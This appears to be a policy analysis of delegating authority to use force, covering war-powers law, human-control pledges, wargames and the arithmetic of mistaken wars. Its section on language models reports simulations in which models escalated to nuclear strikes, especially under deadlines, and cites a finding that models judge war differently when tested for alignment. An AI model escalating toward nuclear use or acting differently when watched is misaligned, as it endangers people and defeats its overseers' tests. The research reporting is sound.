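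Existing law may not help Congress much. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities, and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 President Barack Obama's administration argued that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American troops were in little danger. A future president could make the same argument about an attack by uncrewed vessels or software. Such an attack might also be over before the first report was due.

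### Necessity and proportionality

The UN Charter forbids force between states but lets a state use it in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that the response must be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if the victim has no reasonable alternative, such as negotiation, sanctions or, against a cyber attack, defences short of force. Most scholars consider it proportionate if it does no more than defending against the attack requires.

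The International Court of Justice applied the second test in 2003, when it ruled that American strikes on Iran in 1988 were disproportionate. A mine had badly damaged an American warship without sinking it or killing anyone, and nobody had established who laid it. The United States responded by destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft.

Neither test requires speed. The formula that the need for self-defence must leave "no moment for deliberation" comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Lawyers now use it mainly for the disputed case of a state that strikes before an attack has begun. A state under attack may take time to identify the attacker, move its forces or try diplomacy. If the attack is over, a delay of weeks or months can suggest that the response was punishment rather than defence,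 but a government gains little legally by responding in seconds.

AI could help with some of the judgements. Roscini suggests it could forecast whether an attack will recur, the way some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It could also estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, or test in simulations whether a milder response might work.

He doubts that programmers could turn the tests into code. Software can enforce a speed limit because the limit is a number, but whether an alternative is "reasonable" or damage "excessive" depends on context and on how people weigh different values. Past cases also offer little to learn from, because states have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945 and the circumstances differed so much that one may be a poor guide to the next.

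Some scholars have suggested that if AI can foresee an attack long before it is imminent, the law should let the threatened state strike earlier. Roscini replies that a forecast is only a probability. Even if the forecast were certain, a state expecting an attack in two years would have two years to prevent it by other means, which makes force harder to justify.

If states do let AI decide to use force, Roscini wants a person to be able to interrupt the response, because someone might discover an error, a peaceful alternative might become feasible, or the UN Security Council might take effective action, which suspends the right of self-defence. A person has time to interrupt a response that unfolds over hours, but not a cyber weapon that does its damage in a second, so the fastest automated responses are the hardest to reconcile with his advice.

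### When the machine is wrong

Suppose an uncrewed submarine mistakes two foreign warships on a lawful voyage for attackers and sinks them. On a strict reading of the UN Charter, its owner has broken the law, because there was no armed attack to defend against, though on a more lenient reading an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree.

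Deeks tentatively adopts the lenient reading, with a standard of care that requires a state to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. For a human commander, meeting that standard depends mostly on what he knew when he fired. For an automated system, it also depends heavily on the choices its owner made months or years earlier about training data, testing and protection against hackers.

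She would also require a state, before deploying such a system, to demand very high confidence in its performance, have friendly hackers try to break into it, and test it against a rival autonomous system. If governments think these checks go beyond what is reasonable, she would have them adopt a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution".

The choice of standard could decide the case of the two warships. An owner that had tested its submarine properly might not be responsible under ordinary reasonableness, but probably would be under the stricter standard, because the extra checks should have revealed the fault. In the sonar encounter, Deeks thinks both governments acted unreasonably, since uncrewed vessels are now common enough that they should have foreseen such an encounter.

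Another state might also have caused the error by corrupting the submarine's training data. The owner would then have a better defence, provided it had taken reasonable precautions. But the country that lost its ships may already be considering retaliation. Deeks says the owner should contact that country at once and perhaps let it examine the technical evidence.

Deeks hopes that if states agree in advance on who is responsible for such accidents, victims will react more predictably and fewer accidents will turn into wars. That seems right when both sides want to avoid a war. But an attacker can also blame a malfunction for a deliberate act, just as Iran could blame isolated units for the strike on Oman, and examining the technical evidence may take longer than an angry public will wait. Very few cases show how states would behave, and she presents her conclusions as a starting point.

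### Promises of human control

Governments have promised more human control over nuclear weapons than over other ways of starting a war. The US Defense Department's 2024 nuclear guidance says that a human will remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Erskine and Miller take "in the loop" to mean that people must take part actively and that nothing happens without them. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would break the US promise.

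| Pledge | Nuclear use | Starting a conventional war |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Human control | Not covered |
| US nuclear guidance, 2024 | A human in the loop | Not covered |
| Seoul "Blueprint for Action", September 2024 | Human control and involvement | A warning about escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, but no comparable pledge |
| Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Human control | Not covered |

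None of these is a treaty, and a later government could abandon them. The Seoul blueprint came from an international summit on military AI, and 61 states supported it. China did not endorse it, though Xi accepted human control of nuclear use two months later. Russia, which still has Perimeter, is not party to any of the four. North Korea's law, by contrast, provides for an automatic nuclear strike.

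The nuclear promises were relatively easy to make, because hardly any government wanted to hand those decisions to a machine. Conventional automation is more attractive, and governments already rely on it for missile and network defence. Erskine and Miller add that governments are reluctant to accept limits on how they decide to go to war, and make such decisions in secret. Software that advises a cabinet also doesn't look like a weapon, so negotiators tend to overlook it. A declaration on military AI that 51 countries had signed by November 2023 mostly concerns weapons and the law on how armies fight.

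The UN General Assembly has come closer to filling the gap. In a December 2024 resolution, which Roscini quotes, it stressed the need for safeguards that include human judgement and control over the use of force. That wording could cover the start of a conventional war, but it is in the preamble, and the resolution is not legally binding.

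## What people and AI models do in simulated crises when command is threatened

Few governments have delegated the authority to fight and then lost their leader, as Iran did, so researchers use simulations. They can ask people to play a cabinet whose command system is in danger, and see whether the players hurry, strike first or hand their authority to somebody else. More recently, they have also had language models play the leaders.

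### A wargame with 580 players

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included naval officers, diplomats, graduate students, Silicon Valley technologists and a former head of state. About 70 per cent were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years' professional experience.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region, claimed the region and said it would use any means, including nuclear weapons, to protect it. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

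The researchers also gave each team two handouts of intelligence, whose contents varied at random. Players learned from one whether they had an "exploit", meaning secret access to Other State's nuclear command that would probably stop it from launching for an unknown length of time. They learned from the other whether Other State had the same kind of access to their own command. A team that was vulnerable but had no exploit is close to the position in premise 2, because its enemy might stop it from retaliating and it could not do the same in return.

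| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, nine of the 97 teams that played it did, and all nine had an exploit. About half the teams had one, so if exploits had made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half would have been about 1 in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is only two or three teams and could easily be luck.

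The threatened teams did not strike first. They were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario. Among players with only the weakness, 60 per cent said after the first scenario that the weakness had led to more nuclear restraint, and 48 per cent said so after the second. In their written plans, no team gave fear of its own weakness as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

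Some of this restraint is less reassuring than it seems, because several players held back when they suspected that their weapons would not work. One reported "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". A leader who believes that an order would get through now but not in an hour has a much stronger reason to give it, and no player in the game was in that position.

Teams that held an exploit were keen to use it. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only an exploit attacked the enemy's nuclear command, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a weakness. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces, 39 relied at least partly on a cyber attack. Just over 30 per cent of teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence about attacking was more dangerous than fear of being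 attacked, which fits Gartzke and Lindsay's reasoning about secret access.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit in the game a worst case. They think such access is unlikely unless a country has built a very centralised command system with few backups. This makes it more striking that the weakness did not provoke first strikes. A real attacker would also have less reason to be confident than one in the game.

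Working in groups restrained some players, a check that an officer acting alone on advance orders does not have. One player, acting as head of government, wrote that colleagues had "overruled and impeached" them for pushing to use nuclear weapons. Colleagues also overruled a player who wanted to disable the enemy's command and then launch a nuclear attack.

### Delegation on paper

Some teams responded to the threat to their command by giving up control of their weapons. One team that had both an exploit and a weakness planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and to tell Other State about this. Another team planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. A third wanted to protect its command system by moving it to "an autonomous level".

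This is the game's most direct evidence on delegation, but it is limited. It comes from what teams wrote in their plans. Schneider and colleagues say that "many teams" turned to delegation or automation, but they give numbers only for nuclear alerts and nuclear use, so the study does not show whether delegation was much more common among threatened teams than among the others.

The players also faced no consequences for delegating. Each scenario ended when a team handed in its plan, so no commander could later mistake a network fault for an attack. One team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. In a longer game, someone on a submarine would have had to decide whether the war was lost. With no live opponent, the players could not find out whether announcing such orders would deter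 anyone.

The teams were under little time pressure. Both scenarios together took about three hours, and teams faced no consequences in the game while they were still deliberating. Those that chose to delegate did so after discussion, with all their leaders alive, much as Eisenhower and the Iranian government had. Their plans suggest that some people who fear losing command will arrange for others to act without them, but the game didn't test what the same people would do with only ten minutes left to decide.

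### Machines that fight at the players' command

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The game simulated a conflict in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. Players signalled resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had to act. The speed of the machines then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

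A government that lets its machines fire without human approval shows that it is serious, because it has given up some of its ability to hold back. That loss of control is also part of the danger. If the other side does the same, a small incident can cause both sides' machines to fire. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode for American nuclear weapons would depend on the same kind of signal.

A single wargame can show how such an accident might happen, but not how likely it is. Players could not replay the crisis with the machines under tighter human control to see whether it went better. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios, at both the operational and the strategic level. An article on the game from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation adds that countries will have to deter machines as well as people. A show of force that would make a cautious admiral turn back may not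 deter an autonomous vessel whose designers never considered that signal.

### Putting players on a clock

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, in which the participant plays a president with about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. In late 2021 they tried it on Princeton University students and on policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that most participants picked an escalatory option and very few chose not to respond. Weiner added that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway.

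Their summary for the Princeton program says the results cast doubt on whether a president facing an incoming attack would decide rationally. That may well be right, but time pressure was not the only thing pushing participants towards a launch. They also had to choose from three options. According to The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, other research has found that many people choose not to launch when the list includes that option, and that most choose some form of retaliation when it does not. Given the same list, some participants might have launched even with a whole day to think.

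To separate the two influences, researchers would have to give different people the same choice with different amounts of time. Economists do this with simpler games. In Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues' *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, some players must choose quickly between a hostile and a peaceful move, while others have to wait first. The game involves only one choice and no threat to a command system.

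Time can also help because it lets one side back down. In van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven's *Fight or Flight*, two players compete for a prize, and each knows only their own strength. At any moment a player can fight, flee or keep waiting. A player whose opponent flees wins the prize and a bonus for scaring them off. If the bonus is neither very small nor very large, weaker players tend to flee before anyone fights, so there are fewer battles than when both must choose at once. The researchers' experiment supported their main predictions.

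Something similar may have happened in October 1962, when Khrushchev first rejected the blockade and later backed down. Money at stake in a laboratory is a poor substitute for nuclear war, but the experiment does identify a benefit of slowness apart from clearer thinking, which is that the weaker side has more opportunity to back down. It would have very little in a crisis that ended in an hour.

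### Language models as national leaders

In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models act for imaginary nations. All five escalated in some form, often in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed considerably when the scenario changed.

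Those models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, though developers have since replaced these too. In each of 21 games, two different models or two copies of the same model played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

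In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. This figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the options above that level are threats. Eight of the options involved giving something up, and no model ever chose any of them. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

Twelve of Payne's 21 games ended at a fixed deadline between the twelfth and twentieth turns, and the other nine had only a general limit of 40 turns. The table gives the average severity of each model's moves on Payne's scale, where 80 is a full-scale conventional assault, 250 is a nuclear test as a show of force and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

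| Model | Average move, no fixed deadline | Average move, with a deadline | Wins, no fixed deadline | Wins, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The deadline made GPT-5.2 act far more severely but had almost no effect on how severely the other two models acted. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some dismissed its threats just before it carried them out.

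### What the deadline did

Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking. GPT-5.2 could reason for as long on the fifteenth turn as on the first, but near the end it lacked another chance to act. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about what happens when a player believes that a response will soon be worthless, but not about whether haste makes decisions worse.

The rules also rewarded escalation at the end of the game. If neither side had already won outright, the side holding more territory at the deadline won, and the side that took the more severe action on each turn usually gained territory. A player that was behind on the last turn would certainly lose if it did nothing, and it could strike without worrying about the consequences because the game ended there. "There is no future turn to recover," GPT-5.2 wrote before one nuclear strike. A real leader who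 launched at the end of an ultimatum would still have to face retaliation.

The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the games without them. In one, the opponent seemed ready to launch a nuclear attack within hours, and each leader read in the briefing that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, the opponent was trying to overthrow the government and imprison or execute its leaders. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. But he reports that in early rounds without enforced deadlines, GPT-5.2 backed away even when it had been told that survival required a first strike. The deadlines therefore probably mattered, though 21 games are too few to say how much.

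The scenario about an imminent attack comes closest to the fear of being struck first that Schelling analysed. The three models responded to it very differently. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. Claude first offered to return its forces to their earlier positions, because the intelligence about the coming attack had significant gaps, and it went on to win that game. GPT-5.2 once chose to give a final warning before a nuclear attack, but the simulation changed the warning into an attack.

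This happened because Payne had built in accidents. Whenever a model made a nuclear move, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps more severe, without telling the opponent that it was unintended. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that this rule shaped the headlines about the study. The objection is fair for the number of all-out wars, but the rule does not explain why GPT-5.2 was making nuclear moves in the first place.

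### The same model in a calmer test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on single questions instead of long games. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a real nuclear-armed country on how far to escalate. It could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the answer choices.

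The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, and each recommended an actual nuclear attack in less than 2 per cent. These results differ from Payne's partly because a game that lasts a dozen turns gives a model a dozen opportunities to use nuclear weapons. The questions also had no score to win and no opponent who kept advancing.

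Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a large nuclear strike was a possible response. This significantly increased the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and did not significantly reduce it for any. The choice of country mattered more. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 per cent when the country was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

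The answers also varied between attempts. Models gave the same answer on all five attempts at a question only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A cabinet that asked such a model only once could not tell whether it had received the model's usual answer. Some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

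### From players to presidents

The 21 per cent in the big wargame is not an estimate of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons, because players faced no real consequences and most of the 580 had never led a government or anything similar. The differences between groups are more trustworthy, since all the groups shared these limitations. Even so, real fear might change those differences. Someone who expects to be cut off from the armed forces, or killed, may react to a weakness differently from a player who reads about it on a handout.

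Games are also short. A wargame that ends in an afternoon shows the first plan a group can agree on, which may be more aggressive than what the group would choose after a week. If Kennedy's advisers had had to submit a written plan after three hours on 16 October 1962, they would probably have called for an air strike. The threatened teams' restraint is more impressive because they didn't have a week to cool down.

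Language models are poorer stand-ins for leaders. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that copied human decisions would not capture how strange people are. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two AI-led nuclear powers and say that nobody yet knows whether the escalation in such games comes from the model, the instructions or the rules. Models also judge war differently when researchers test them for alignment, according to *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), so their answers in a study may differ from the ones they would give in actual use.

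Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame that relies on language models should inform policy without a documented safety case that outsiders can audit. He sees a particular problem when models both play the leaders and decide what happens next, because the same software then produces the plan and determines whether it succeeds. He thinks open-ended games are better used for finding faults in AI systems that might influence real decisions.

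Payne's study is valuable for that purpose. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have expected a cautious adviser, perhaps too cautious, but on the last day of an ultimatum it might have recommended a nuclear strike.

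## Whether the time saved is worth the added risk

Premises 4 and 5 hold only if delegation improves the chance of a reply enough to justify the added risk of a mistaken war, and if no safer measure would work nearly as well. Nobody can measure either effect precisely, but simple arithmetic shows what a supporter of delegation has to believe.

### A sum with invented numbers

Suppose a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of suffering an attack that disables its leadership. It would now be able to retaliate after 90 per cent of such attacks. Delegating authority would raise that to 99 per cent, but would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a false trigger starts a war.

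Over 100,000 years, the country would suffer about 100 disabling attacks. Delegation would let it reply to nine that would otherwise go unanswered, but false triggers would start ten wars. Delegation is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of each additional reply is at least about 1.1 times the harm of a mistaken war.

The government could first spread out its successors and add backup communications. If this raised the chance of a reply to 98 per cent without delegation, also delegating would produce only one more reply, and the false triggers would still start ten wars.

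| Measure | Replies rescued in 100,000 years | Mistaken wars in 100,000 years | What a rescued reply must be worth, compared with the harm of a mistaken war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation alone (90% to 99%) | 9 | 10 | 1.1 times |
| Safer command alone (90% to 98%) | 8 | 0 | Anything above zero |
| Delegation added to safer command (98% to 99%) | 1 | 10 | 10 times |

The table assumes that relying on successors and radios never leads to a mistaken war, which is nearly true. It also leaves out money. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, argue that hardening communications against every possible disaster would be prohibitively expensive, while predelegation is "essentially free". But that excludes the cost of mistaken wars. If such a war did $10 trillion of damage, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would cost an average of $1 billion a year.

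The value of a rescued reply depends on the war. A conventional reply can sink an invasion fleet or destroy launchers that are still firing, so it may save a great deal. A nuclear reply after the country's cities have been destroyed saves much less and may provoke another attack. A mistaken nuclear war begins with both countries intact, so they have more to lose. One rescued nuclear reply hardly seems worth ten such wars, so the case for delegating authority to use nuclear weapons depends almost entirely on deterrence.

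People can also agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a description of the hawks and doves of October 1962. The hawks wanted whatever was most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted whatever made nuclear catastrophe least likely, even if it was less effective at removing the missiles.

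### What deterrence adds

Delegation may also deter attacks. If it cut the chance of a disabling attack by a tenth, the country would suffer 90 such attacks in 100,000 years instead of 100. If an attack does as much harm as a mistaken war, the ten attacks prevented would offset the ten mistaken wars it would start, and any value in the replies that delegation makes possible would be a net benefit.

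This is the best argument for delegation, but safer command weakens it too. An attacker presumably cares about the chance of escaping a reply, which delegation alone lowers from 10 to 1 per cent. If that drop prevents ten attacks, and the number prevented is proportional to the size of the drop, safer command alone would prevent about nine. Adding delegation would prevent about one more but still cause the same ten wars.

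Six weeks before the strike on Khamenei, Wu (2026) argued in *When Decapitation No Longer Matters* that delegation could make a first strike pointless. Striking first makes sense only if it reduces the retaliation that follows. If leaders have authorised their forces to retaliate without further approval in the crisis, killing those leaders doesn't reduce the retaliation, a condition Wu calls "decapitation irrelevance". Wu limits the argument to cases where the target can do serious harm in return and the attacker can't be sure of having destroyed everything the target could retaliate with.

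Wu goes too far in claiming that attacks on other targets reduce retaliation only by influencing whoever decides on it. Destroying launchers reduces it directly, as Iran found in June 2025, because a destroyed launcher can't fire even if someone has authorised a strike. Decapitation irrelevance also doesn't require delegation. Wu's definition requires only that losing a country's leaders make no real difference to the probability, scale or certainty of retaliation, and a good set of successors could achieve that.

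In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a threat work better. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically. The participants were two samples of the public, of about 800 and 1,060 people, and 117 members of Parliament.

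| Result | First public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher with automation | About 39% either way |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower with automation | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | About 13 points higher with automation | 28% with automation, 26% without, too close to tell apart |

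The politicians were more willing to give way to the machine even though they thought it no more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that backing down from a computer would be easier to explain to voters. In the second public sample, automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

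The experiment fits decapitation only loosely. In it, Putin was using the threat to protect a conquest, so the main doubt was whether he would really carry it out. When a country has just lost its government, the main doubt is whether it can retaliate, since it has plenty of will to do so. The researchers also told all participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which a real enemy might not know. They stress that their findings do not mean states should build such systems. If automated threats also work for aggressors, a system that improves one country's deterrence may leave another country worse off.

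### Inputs that nobody knows

The result depends heavily on two rates that nobody has measured. The table shows how much a rescued reply would have to be worth to justify the added risk, as a multiple of the harm of a mistaken war. It holds the rise in replies at nine percentage points and leaves out deterrence.

| Yearly chance of a disabling attack | False triggers start a war 1 year in 100,000 | 1 year in 10,000 | 1 year in 1,000 |
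|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 | 111 |

Supporters and opponents of delegation could each pick reasonable-sounding numbers from this table to support their case. The argument from deterrence is just as sensitive to the numbers chosen. If the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 and false triggers are ten times as common as in the first example, delegation would have to deter every attack to make up for the mistaken wars.

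The best-known attempt to estimate this kind of error rate is Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), which modelled how false alarms might lead American or Russian leaders to launch nuclear missiles. The median estimate was a 0.9 per cent chance per year and the mean was 2 per cent, but the 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a 350-fold difference. These figures are for leaders who decide under time pressure, so they can't be applied directly to officers or machines with advance authority.

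The range is so wide because the most important events have never happened. Barrett and colleagues had counts of alarms in the United States from 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 low-level alerts a year and between none and two that were more serious. But no leader has ever launched in response to an alarm, so they had to estimate the chance of a launch from a record that contains none. Their formula implies that after *n* alarms without a launch, the average estimate of the chance of a launch at the next one is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 12 after ten alarms. A newly written delegation order has no history, so the formula would start at 1 in 2, a figure that reflects the lack of data more than the risk of the order itself.

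The long peace narrows the range of plausible estimates a little. If the yearly chance of such a war were 7 per cent, the chance of forty years without one would be about 1 in 18. At a yearly chance of 0.9 per cent, it would be about 70 per cent, and at lower rates it would be higher still. The record is therefore some evidence against the highest estimates, but it cannot distinguish a small risk from a tiny one.

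Engineers estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants by combining the failure rates of many parts. Hellman, a cryptographer who also works on nuclear risk, points out that a cooling pump either works or has failed, while crises come in degrees and it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 interrelated ways a nuclear war could begin but does not give a total probability.

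Experts disagree about the chance of attack as well. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 specialists gave a median chance of 5 per cent that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045, while 41 people with good forecasting records gave 1 per cent. Spread evenly over about 21 years, these chances are roughly 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000 per year. The invented figure of 1 in 1,000 lies between them, but the survey covered nuclear catastrophes from any cause, and a disabling attack could also be conventional.

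The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, that an overall figure may be of limited use for policy, and that comparing options is more promising. Comparison suits this problem well because, whatever the true rates of attack and error, delegation adds less to a country's ability to retaliate if the country has already made its command safer.

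### Other ways to keep a reply

Dispersing leaders and protecting forces make a reply to an attack more likely without letting anyone start a war on their own. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) wants the United States to give up using nuclear weapons first and launching them on warning, and to build a command system that can keep working after an attack. The president would then not need to decide before the missiles land. The tougher communications that the Institute for Defense Analyses recommended would help for the same reason.

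Feaver and Geers object that succession is too slow. The officials in line might die together or be out of contact, and few of them know enough about nuclear plans to run a war. This objection is serious if retaliation has to come within minutes. If submarines can wait days to retaliate, a slow succession does much less harm, and the new president has time for a briefing.

A government can also delay the reply itself. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, proposes "decide under attack". A president who receives an uncertain warning would order a reply that begins a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any land-based missiles that survive. If the warning turns out to be false, the president cancels the order before anything is launched. If the attack is real and kills the president,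 the forces carry out the order.

| What happens | Immediate launch | No launch | Order with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | Reply | No reply if the president dies first | Reply, even if the president dies |
| The warning is false | War by mistake | Narrow escape | The president cancels the order |

Winnefeld admits that this could fail if a false warning led to an order and the president or the whole command system was then lost for an unrelated reason before anyone cancelled it. He thinks the odds are minuscule. He is probably right about accidents, but a hacker who forged the warning might also cut the communications needed to cancel the order. The option also requires the president to receive some warning, so a country would still need successors in case of a strike like the one on Khamenei's compound.

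More time seems to reduce mistakes, at least in Barrett and colleagues' model. If the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median yearly chance of war would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If both countries instead lowered their alert level half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent.

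A government that gives authority in advance can limit it to defence. Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegating nuclear weapons was much stronger for air-defence missiles than for bombers. An air-defence missile is useful for only a few minutes, and an enemy would be under less pressure to escalate because the missiles would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. Eisenhower still worried that using them could affect allies who had not been consulted.

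Reversible steps are safer still. When China announces drills around Taiwan, Taiwanese forces immediately set up a response centre and send units to their positions with live ammunition, according to Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense's *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025). If the drills end peacefully, the units go home. An unnecessary deployment uses fuel, deprives troops of sleep and may lead to a tense day at sea, but deploying early can give forces the hours to prepare that Israel lacked in October 1973.

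Besides the danger of accidents, a commander with wider authority may interpret it generously. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Feaver and Geers add that a commander with advance authority must be able to make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Otherwise the arrangement would fail in the emergency it was meant for.

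### Approval that can survive losses

Requiring a few approvals from a larger group can reduce both the risk that an attack kills or cuts off the only person who can authorise force and the risk that one of many people able to act alone does so in a false alarm. Suppose any three of nine officials can together authorise force, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being alive and in contact after an attack. If those chances are independent, at least three are available 99.6 per cent of the time. Suppose also that in a false alarm, when all nine are in contact, each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving.

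| Who must approve | Enough people available after an attack | Wrong approval in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 70% | 1% |
| Any one of nine officials | More than 99.9% | 9% |
| Any three of nine | 99.6% | 0.008% |
| Any five of nine | 90% | Almost never |
| Three named people, all of them | 34% | 0.0001% |

This works because the pool is large. Letting any three of nine people approve greatly increases the chance of a reply, whereas requiring two specific people to approve along with the president would halve it. The rule need not depend on trust alone, because cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a code into nine parts so that any three recreate it and any two reveal nothing.

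Most American proposals for shared approval aim instead to prevent a president from starting a nuclear war alone. *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* describes plans to require Congress or other officials to approve the first use of nuclear weapons. Supporters say the president would remain free to respond to an attack. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, forecasters considered ending the president's sole authority relatively unimportant for reducing the risk, and put more hope in a crisis communication system among several countries. They were not asked about a rule to keep retaliation possible after the leader is gone.

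The figure of 99.6 per cent assumes that each official's chance of being reachable is independent of the others', and an enemy will try to change that. If all nine are in one building, they survive or die together, and the chance of approval falls back to 70 per cent. The strike on Khamenei's compound showed how quickly a long list of officials can shrink. The rule is also weaker if one attack in ten cuts a communications network that all nine share. If each official's overall chance of being reachable stays at 70 per cent, the chance of reaching at least three falls to about 90 per cent, so the rule fails about 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.4 per cent.

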